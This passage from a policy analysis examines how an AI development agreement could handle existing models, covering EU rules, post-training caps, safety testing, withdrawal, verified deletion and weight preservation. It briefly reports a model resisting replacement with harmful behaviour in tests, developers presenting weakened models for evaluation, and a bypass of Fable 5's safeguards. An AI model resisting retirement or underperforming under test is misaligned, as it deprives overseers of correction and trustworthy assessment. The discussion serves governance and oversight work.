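The closest rules in force are in the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Companies must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, they normally also have to test it for serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they had already put on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The MIRI draft instead lets an old model keep its status indefinitely.

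Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that changes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties then cover only the change, unless the original model carries systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

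The table applies both rules to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The times assume 100,000 H100s at half speed.

| | MIRI draft | EU one-third rule |
|---|---|---|
| Further training before the rule applies | 10^23 FLOP | about 3.3×10^25 FLOP |
| Share of the original training | 0.1% | 33% |
| Time needed | 33 minutes | 7.7 days |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | about $110,000 | about $37 million |
| Whom the rule covers | everyone | companies other than the original developer |
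| Above the line | the training is illegal | the company takes on a provider's duties |

The EU's threshold is about 330 times higher, and exceeding it is legal. If the original developer keeps its training compute secret and a modifier can't estimate it, the modifier uses a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for a model with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. For this model, the threshold would drop to 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

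No such threshold applies to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. In principle, a company could double its model's training and EU law would still treat it as the same model.

It is less clear whether a modified old model keeps the extra time. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), published shortly before the guidelines, argued that every modified version should keep it. The law firm thought it farcical to regulate a small tweak to a model that was still exempt, and expected any line between small and large changes to be arbitrary. The European Commission's FAQ gives the 2027 deadline and the one-third rule but does not explain how they combine.

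The firm's solution would be unsafe in an agreement to limit AI development, because a developer could add any amount of training to an old model and keep the old terms. A fixed cap on added training is also somewhat arbitrary, but developers can calculate in advance whether they would exceed it.

The EU amended its AI Act in summer 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left the core duties of general-purpose model providers unchanged, according to Your AI Reference, an unsigned website and a weak source. The changes that law firms and regulators describe mostly concern finished AI systems. Providers of systems that generate text, images or sound got more time to label the output if the system was on the market before 2 August 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

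The amendments also clarified the transition for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or migration control. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the rules apply, other units of the same type and model also benefit from the transition, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for copies of weights. Otherwise a company that moved a registered model to a new server could lose the right to run it.

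### Counting each run or the total

The MIRI draft bans "any post-training run" above 10^23 FLOP, and the version on the book's website uses nearly the same words. Read literally, this limits the size of each run but not the total across runs. A site with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could do 100 runs of 10^23 FLOP in under two and a half days. Together they would use 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling for a new model.

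In declared data centres, the approval rule would probably stop someone from training a model further through many separate runs, since inspectors would notice 100 requests to train the same model. But runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The owner of 16 H100s, which take about a week to do a run of nearly that size, could do 50 in a year, or 5×10^23 FLOP in total, without breaking the cap.

A limit on total further training would be safer, but drafters would have to define what counts toward it. A single allowance for a whole family of models works if one company owns them all, but not for an open-weight model, where thousands of people train their own copies without knowing what the others have done. For each version, drafters could instead count only the training that led from the published weights to that version. Two hobbyists who each added 6×10^22 FLOP to the original would then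 both be within the cap. If the second started from the first one's version, the second version's total would be 1.2×10^23 FLOP, which is over the cap. Anyone who merged several versions would have to add their totals together.

The allowance might also have to last for decades. An allowance of 10^23 FLOP spread over ten years is 10^22 a year, which still seems enough for small updates, especially since a model can look up recent events with a search tool. Allowing 10^23 FLOP every year would add up to 10^24 after ten years, as much as the draft allows for training a new model.

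Reinforcement learning creates another counting problem, because much of the computing can go into generating the model's own attempts at a task. A developer could generate the attempts in a separate job, call that ordinary use, and count only the weight updates. The cap should therefore also cover the computing that produces training data. Checking this would be new work for regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no existing regime has an independent technical way to tell whether a developer has got around a threshold through fine-tuning or distillation (training one model on another's answers).

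### How much an old model can gain

The cap matters less if developers can make large gains below it, and the evidence suggests they often can. The cleanest measurements, from 2023 to 2025, compare the same or closely related models before and after an improvement. Some of the tests used are now too easy for leading models.

**Reinforcement learning** can bring large gains but may need more compute than the cap allows. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model reports that R1 solved 80% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, up from 39% for its starting model, DeepSeek-V3. A later version of the paper, published in Nature, reports that the post-training took about 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, which has the same 16-bit speed as the H100. At half the chip's peak speed, that is about 2.6×10^23 FLOP, more than twice the cap.

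The result is different if the cap applies to each run separately. About 1.8×10^23 FLOP went into an earlier experimental model and about 7×10^22 into R1 itself. DeepSeek could legally have done the R1 run under such a cap, and could have split the earlier model's run in two to comply.

Under the EU rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, so its threshold is about 10^24 FLOP. Making R1 from V3 took less than that, so another company that had done it would not have become a provider.

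Large developers now use much more reinforcement learning. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing as pre-training, the first large training run. If training the whole model took 5×10^26 FLOP, reinforcement learning used about 2,500 times the MIRI draft's cap of 10^23 FLOP per run. OpenAI hoped to build later models on the base of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and the draft would hold each training run for those models to the same cap.

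**Distillation** can take very little compute. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues took an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights and trained it on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, few enough to stay undeclared under the MIRI draft, and used roughly 10^19 FLOP, about one eight-thousandth of the cap. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 8 to 17 problems out of 30, partly because the researchers also made it think for longer. With so few problems, the exact gain is uncertain.

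Distillation can also carry an old model's abilities into a new one. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could use up to 10^24 FLOP to train a new model on the answers of an old model trained with 10^26. The technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques, but that list applies only above 10^22 FLOP.

**Longer reasoning** can improve a model's answers without further training. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model scored 74% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. A user who pays for 1,000 times as much computing on one problem can therefore get much better answers from the same weights.

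**Tools** can help even more. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez, Wettig and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo software for searching, editing and running code. The model solved 12.5% of a set of real programming problems, compared with 1.3% when it only received relevant files and wrote an answer.

| Method | Score before | Score after | Extra training | Does the 10^23 cap stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
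| Reinforcement learning (DeepSeek-V3 to R1) | 39% | 80% | about 2.6×10^23 FLOP | Only if it counts the total, or the developer doesn't split runs |
| Distillation (*s1*) | 27% | 57% | about 10^19 FLOP | No |
| Longer reasoning (o1, from 1 to 1,000 attempts) | 74% | 93% | none | No |
| Tools (GPT-4 Turbo on programming problems) | 1.3% | 12.5% | none | No |

Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023) measured such gains by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the methods they studied were equivalent to more than five times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. By this measure, one good improvement could make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP perform like one trained with 5×10^26 FLOP. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Gains from different methods overlap, so developers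 can't simply multiply them.

These numbers probably overstate the gains that would remain after an agreement began. Developers have already applied the known methods to their newest models, and the MIRI draft would ban research into better ones, including better ways to run a finished model. Older open-weight models have more room to improve. Scher and colleagues still regard a breakthrough in fine-tuning or the use of finished models as a major risk to the agreement, partly because it could come with little warning. MIRI also lists the uncertain effect of post-training and longer reasoning among the weaknesses of FLOP limits.

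### Old models that are dangerous to run

Free use of old models makes sense only if they are safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through use alone. But the draft protects whatever models exist when it enters into force, which MIRI roughly expected to happen one or two years later, after further progress.

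In September 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 version, one way for a model to reach this level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. If the MIRI draft had entered into force in October 2026, Astra would have been an existing model, and OpenAI could have offered it to anyone.

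Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could cause catastrophic harm through use alone, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would need more invasive measures than their draft contains. They apply the same reasoning to models that can do much of the work of AI research, because better algorithms would make up for the limits on hardware. OpenAI has said it plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If an agreement took effect after OpenAI had built one, the company could claim the right to keep running it.

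The draft gives inspectors few powers over an existing model that turns out to be dangerous. Its technical body can require tests only of models that developers have trained or post-trained within the agreement's limits. Nobody could require a test of Astra if OpenAI left it alone, but the technical body could if OpenAI retrained it to make it safer. The draft requires chips to be switched off if inspectors can't monitor them well enough, but this doesn't help because running an existing model isn't prohibited. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP thresholds for 30 days, but can't use that power to restrict how models are used. No article specifically prohibits a company from publishing an existing model's weights, and no later rule could restore control once they were published.

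The United States and China could amend the agreement only if both agreed, and one of them would probably host the model. The draft's one condition on use is that a state that withdraws must show it can no longer deploy systems above the agreement's thresholds, so the right to run large old models depends on membership.

Checking how people use a model is harder than checking whether anyone is training one. A model that looks for flaws in a bank's software does much the same calculations whether the bank or a thief gave the instructions, so inspectors can't tell the two apart from power readings. They would need to know what users ask and who they are. Many companies already check requests for signs that a user wants to make a biological weapon, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how complete these checks are or whether they would still work for more capable models.

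Existing compute thresholds do not provide a template for these limits. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the one in the revoked American executive order imposes any duties on running a model. It concludes that compute thresholds help identify potentially capable models but do not govern what happens after training.

Some proposals would limit how fast computers may run. For instance, Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 operations per second would apply to both old and new models. It would restrict how many copies of a model can work at once and how long each can reason. It would do little against a single break-in, because that might need only a few servers.

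Companies can control how a model is used much better while they keep its weights private. They can refuse customers, keep records and withdraw dangerous features. Once they publish the weights, they can do none of this for copies that other people run.

### Unconditional, tested or temporary status

An agreement could let existing models run without conditions, only after a safety test, or for a fixed period. The choice matters mainly for private models.

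| Status | Effect on a private model like Astra | Effect on an open-weight model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Its owner may offer it to anyone | Nothing changes | Protects dangerous models |
| After a safety test | Limits on use if it fails | Data centres can refuse to run it, but private copies remain | Tests miss capabilities |
| Expires on a set date | Its owner must apply for renewal | The same as for a failed test | Governments can turn renewal into a bargaining tool |

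Allowing existing models without conditions is the easiest option to negotiate, since no party has to judge a rival's model or reveal its own. It also avoids the risk that inspectors steal secrets while testing models. It makes little practical difference for models whose weights are already published, but it gives up the best chance to control how private models are used.

A safety test would suit an existing model better than a planned one. MIRI would ideally limit capabilities directly, but it limits training FLOP instead because nobody can measure a model's capabilities until training is over, when it may be too late. An existing model has already finished training, so testers can examine it.

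Current tests of AI models are unreliable. MIRI notes that they often fail to reveal what a model can do, predict real-world behaviour poorly and leave out interactions with other systems. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues argue against using tests as the main trigger for a pause because no set of tests can cover every risk. Developers would also have a reason to present a weak version of their model for testing.

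Testers could reduce this problem by first improving the model as an outsider might, giving it tools and long reasoning time and post-training it up to the cap. Even then, they would learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. Drafters should therefore use tests to add restrictions and not treat a pass as proof of safety.

If 300 models qualified for testing and each took a team a month, ten teams would need two and a half years to test them all. Models would need provisional approval to run in the meantime, and the most capable should be tested first.

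The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold. The developer may contest the presumption, but the systemic-risk duties stay in place unless the Commission accepts its argument. An AI agreement could similarly presume that a large private model needs limits on its use unless its owner shows otherwise.

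Keeping test results secret would be the hardest part for the United States and China. A report on Astra's hacking ability would be valuable to Chinese intelligence, and the MIRI draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments. Drafters would have to make an exception for test results, perhaps by running the tests at the owner's site and sharing only whether the model passed. Each government would then have to trust the testers without seeing their detailed findings.

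Permission to use an existing model could be temporary, since people may find better ways to use it. The draft agreement already has a review conference every three years, and permissions could expire then. Scher and colleagues recognise that new prompting methods could suddenly improve an old model, and they assign the technical body to watch for them. An expiry date would require the body to reassess each model even if nobody had complained.

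If permissions to use existing models expired, the effect would depend on the voting rule. If renewal required the consent of both the United States and China, either could shut down the other's models by refusing. If both had to agree to end a permission, each would protect its own companies and no permission would end. The agreement could avoid both problems by automatically renewing permission for any model that passed a test whose standard the two governments had set in advance. Businesses that depend on a model would also need notice, perhaps a year, before it became unavailable.

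A workable rule would probably combine the three. Open-weight models could keep running without a permit, since a permit requirement could not be enforced on privately held copies. Private models above a high threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, could run provisionally from the first day if their owners kept the weights secure and unpublished and recorded who used the model. Each would then be tested, starting with the most capable, and retested every three years. A model that failed, as Astra might, could stay available to a small group of approved users in monitored data centres, which would preserve some of its value for defending computer systems.

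## Withdrawing models that are already in use

Some existing models will no longer be allowed to run because they failed a safety test, nobody registered them in time, or their permission expired. An agreement has to state whether the company must then stop selling the model, stop using it internally, lock the weights away under the joint control of several governments, or delete them. Inspectors can confirm that a company has stopped selling a model by trying to buy access to it, but they can't confirm that it has deleted every copy.

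### Four ways to withdraw a model

| Step | What it achieves | What remains possible | How an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| End public access | Customers lose the model | The developer and its government can still use it | Try to buy access, including through resellers |
| End internal use | Nobody runs the model in declared data centres | Someone could load the file again within hours | Match running models to the register and re-run samples of work |
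| Joint custody | No government or company can open the stored copy alone | Someone could use a copy that the developer kept back | Compare the file with its registered hash, then check the seals |
| Deletion | The known copies are gone for good | Someone could use a copy that the developer kept back | Watch staff wipe or shred the drives |

A company can end public access to a model within hours if no one else has the weights. This protects against misuse by customers, but it does little about a model that speeds up AI research, since the company that made it would mostly use it internally. For example, OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra but could still run it.

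An agreement that ends internal use of withdrawn models has to define "use". A safety team that runs a withdrawn model to study its faults is using it, and so is a security team that runs one to look for weaknesses in the company's own software. The agreement could allow both on a few listed servers that inspectors monitor. Limits on internal use would be hard to enforce outside declared data centres, because an undeclared cluster can hold a very large model.

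Joint custody would use encryption so that no government could open the file alone. A transfer might go like this:

1. In a room with no outside connection, inspectors compute the hash of the file and compare it with the register.
2. The American side encrypts the file with its own secret key, and the Chinese side encrypts the result with another.
3. Each government stores a copy of the encrypted file, which is useless without both keys.
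4. Inspectors shred the computer and every drive that held the readable file.

Either government could make the model unrecoverable by destroying its own key. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a method in 1979 that avoids this by splitting a key into shares and letting a chosen number of them rebuild it. If any two of three shares were enough, losing one would do no harm. But if the agreement's technical body held the third share, it could open the file with Washington and without Beijing, so both governments would probably insist on a rule that requires both their keys.

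Deleting a model removes the risk that someone steals the stored copy or that its custodians change their minds, but it also removes a tool that inspectors may need. A registered hash can't identify a retrained copy, whereas inspectors with the original weights could recognize a lightly retrained copy because its weights stay numerically close to the originals.

### What a proof of erasure shows

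Inspectors can account for chips because factories record how many they made, but nobody records how many times a model's files have been copied. A data centre with 100,000 H100s that used 16 for each copy of a model would have 6,250 copies in its chips' memory at once. Cutting the power erases those copies but not the ones on disks and in backups. Inspectors could examine every drive they know about and still miss one that an employee took home.

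In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to show that a single small embedded device has erased its contents. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, and the device must return a short code computed from all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so the device can store it only by overwriting whatever was there. A one-terabyte drive that secretly kept 10 gigabytes of old weights would be missing 10 gigabytes of the random data and would have practically no chance of returning the right code.

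The proof holds only if the device has no hidden space and no connection to other storage. Solid-state drives have spare capacity that the computer can't normally access. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested such drives in 2011 and found that overwriting all the accessible space twice usually, but not always, erased them. Some manufacturers had also implemented the drives' built-in erase commands incorrectly.

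At a large site, shredding the drives would probably be simpler than overwriting them. Filling 100 petabytes of storage with random data over a connection of one terabit per second would take about nine days. The same storage fits on 5,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, which a shredder could destroy faster. Either way, inspectors would know that these drives no longer hold the model, but not whether someone had copied it beforehand.

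Other evidence can reduce that doubt, and the most useful is a record of who could reach the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1% chance of having kept a copy. If 500 people had access, at least one copy almost certainly survives. With 50 people the chance is about 39%, and with five it is about 5%. A developer that wants others to believe it has deleted a model should therefore restrict access long before anyone asks for the deletion, and keep the weights at only a few sites.

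Limits on outgoing data help too. If a server holding the weights can send out only one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes more than 11 days to leave, and the transfer would appear in the traffic logs. The logs have to come from equipment that the developer can't alter, such as network taps that inspectors could attach to a data centre. Inspectors could also interview engineers separately about where they kept backups and look for places that only some of them mention. This would work best where staff can speak freely, so it would work poorly in a military laboratory.

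Even though governments cooperated, the effort to destroy or collect the world's smallpox samples left doubt about whether any had been missed. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or sent them to two approved sites, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials from the 1950s. Governments have also repeatedly put off destroying the two official stocks, largely because some scientists want them for research on drugs and vaccines.

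### Models that American regulators ordered deleted

The best-documented orders to delete AI models come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), an overview by the law firm Mintz, quotes FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who argued that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from it or from any algorithm developed with it.

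| Company and year of the order | What it had to delete | Deadline | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' data and any algorithms derived from it | 10 days after the order took effect | Sworn statement, access to documents and computers |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Models developed with its users' face data | 90 days | Sworn statement, compliance report after a year |
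| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Models built on children's data collected without proper consent | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Shoppers' photos and videos, and models derived from them | 45 days | Yearly certification by the chief executive |

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an app. The FTC's *Final Order* required it to name everyone with whom it had shared the data and to hand over passwords to its computers. An inspector would ask for the same information about copied weights. But the company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute, so there may have been nobody left to comply with the order.

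Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, it had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury and keep records. FTC staff could interview any employee who agreed to talk, and could pose as customers. The company, by then renamed Paravision, filed its compliance report in May 2022. Its chief executive swore that it had sent the required statements on time and that the technology it sold was not trained on data from the app. The published report describes no outside check of the deletion. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* reports that the FTC agreed to publish the document after the group asked for it.

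In March 2022 a court approved an order requiring WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy work that used children's data from its Kurbo diet app, according to the FTC. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for shoplifters and wrongly flagged customers. It had to delete its own files and, within 60 days, identify every outside company that had received the photos and videos and tell them to delete theirs, according to HIPAA Journal. The FTC also required independent assessors to examine Rite Aid's information security programme, but not to confirm that the models were gone.

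The FTC therefore relied mainly on sworn statements. That is reasonable for a company in San Francisco, where lying could lead to prosecution and a former employee could expose the lie. Sworn statements would be much less reliable from a government that wanted to keep the model, since no prosecutor would be likely to charge the officials who signed them. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, and Paravision could go on selling face recognition trained on other data. A company that had to delete its best language model might lose most of its business.

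Drafters can still use the orders' wording, which covers algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from the forbidden data. If an AI agreement used the same words for a withdrawn model, it would also cover every later model that a company had trained on that model's answers or built on its weights. One practical difficulty is that developers don't design AI systems to be rolled back to an earlier point, according to Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, quoted in CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool*. Ben Winters, a privacy lawyer, told CyberScoop that a company with poor records would probably have to delete more than necessary. Drafters could encourage good record-keeping by presuming that a model descends from a withdrawn one unless its developer's records show otherwise.

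American regulators may order deletion less often in future. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that FTC commissioner Mark Meador called deletion one of "the more extreme measures" but left it available. On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas that required no deletion.

### When Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

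In June 2026, the US government forced the temporary withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, a leading language model. Anthropic had released it on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved security organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government applied export controls to both models on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

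The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It added a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

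Anthropic argues that the danger was small, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though government researchers tested the new safeguards and, by the company's account, considered them extremely strong. The new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

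Withdrawing one model achieves little if others with the same capabilities stay on sale. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for rating methods of bypassing safeguards, and its first criterion is how much a method lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow. A treaty body would need to make a similar comparison before ordering a withdrawal, and might have to order the withdrawal of a group of models at once.

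The suspension was quick because Anthropic controlled the weights and one government had authority over the company. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in American use of export controls on AI. An international order would take longer if the United States and China first had to agree that a model was dangerous. The June controls also targeted foreigners, so they set no precedent for letting a foreign inspector check that a model had stopped running.

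### When companies retire models

Companies regularly withdraw models for commercial reasons. The cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, and the chips that run old models could be running newer ones. An agreement that prevented larger new models would give companies less reason to retire old ones, so they might keep them in service for much longer.

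Users can become strongly attached to a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that was probably still several hundred thousand people.

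Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and to programmers who ask for it, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. An agreement could use a similar arrangement for a model that loses general approval but is not very dangerous, letting businesses keep using it in a monitored data centre for a fixed time while they test a replacement. A model withdrawn because it can help people attack power grids could not have this transition period, and its users would get as little warning as Fable 5's did.

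### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

Even a leak or a one-day release can make it impossible to recall every copy of a model. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies stayed online. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published a model called WizardLM-2 and removed it within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic answers. Users had already copied it and uploaded it again.

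Older models are no easier to withdraw. In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image model, from the hosting site Hugging Face. Programs that automatically downloaded the model from there stopped working, and volunteers soon uploaded a copy at a similar address.

Nobody knows how many copies of a popular open-weight model exist, but there are clearly too many for inspectors to trace. Meta said in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. Download counts overstate the number of holders, since one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times, but they also miss copies that people pass to each other. According to Hugging Face's chief executive, users posted more than 500 modified versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the site within a week of its release in January 2025, and these had 2.5 million downloads, about five times as many as the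 original.

Governments could still order the main hosting sites to remove a dangerous model. This would deter casual users and break software that downloads the model each time it starts. Anyone determined to find the weights would probably succeed, especially if a site in a non-member country still offered them. Removing modified versions would take more work, because many have new names and some no longer mention the original.

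Limits on running a model at scale would do more. Inspectors could require declared data centres to refuse to run a withdrawn model, and could compare the weights of suspicious models with the published originals. But these checks would miss small owners. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so at one byte each it fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, too few to require declaration under the MIRI draft. DeepSeek reported that its servers produced 168 billion tokens of answers in one day in February 2025, using about 1,800 chips on average. At a tenth of that output per chip, one eight-chip server could still write about 15,000 long answers a day. That is too few for a popular chatbot but enough for a small group planning a cyberattack.

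The remaining option is to make the harm itself harder to cause. If a published model can find flaws in common software, the software's maintainers should use the model to find and fix them first, so a ban on running the model would need an exception for maintainers. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether orders contain sequences from dangerous viruses, and many already do. Banks can add checks against automated fraud. These defences take months or years to build, and some harms have no good defence. An agreement would therefore gain much more by stopping developers from publishing dangerous weights than by trying to recall the weights after publication.

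### Reasons to keep the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz wrote that the steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories, but that practical access to old models still needed a solution.

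Anthropic gives four reasons to take care when retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable. Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones. Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 first argued for its survival by ethical means, then turned to harmful behaviour when the testers left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will make such behaviour less likely. Its most speculative reason is that models may have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

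Research is a strong reason to keep a dangerous model, because people building defences need to know what it can do. If a model contributes to a disaster, investigators will also want to run it again to test whether its developer should have noticed the problem. The Everalbum order similarly let the company keep anything that a court or government agency required as evidence. Scientists also need a model to repeat published work that used it.

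The argument from users supports continued access rather than storage, since someone who misses GPT-4o can't use a locked file. The evidence from tests is harder to weigh. Models might resist retirement less if they expect to be preserved, but they could have other reasons to resist, and a developer should not have to keep a dangerous system in use to avoid provoking it. Joint custody would address the concern about irreversible loss just as well as a company's own archive does.

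Custody might preserve weights for longer than Anthropic's pledge, which lasts only as long as the company exists. Cambridge Analytica went bankrupt before the FTC could issue an order against it. Drafters could require a bankrupt developer's withdrawn models to go to the custodians instead of being sold with its other assets.

The argument against custody is that a stored model could be put back into use. A thief or a government that left the agreement would need both keys, so neither is likely to recover the model. The United States and China could reopen the file together, but they could also jointly amend the agreement and train a new model. Deletion would add the most protection when a model is so dangerous that one theft could cause a catastrophe, but only if no one had kept another copy.
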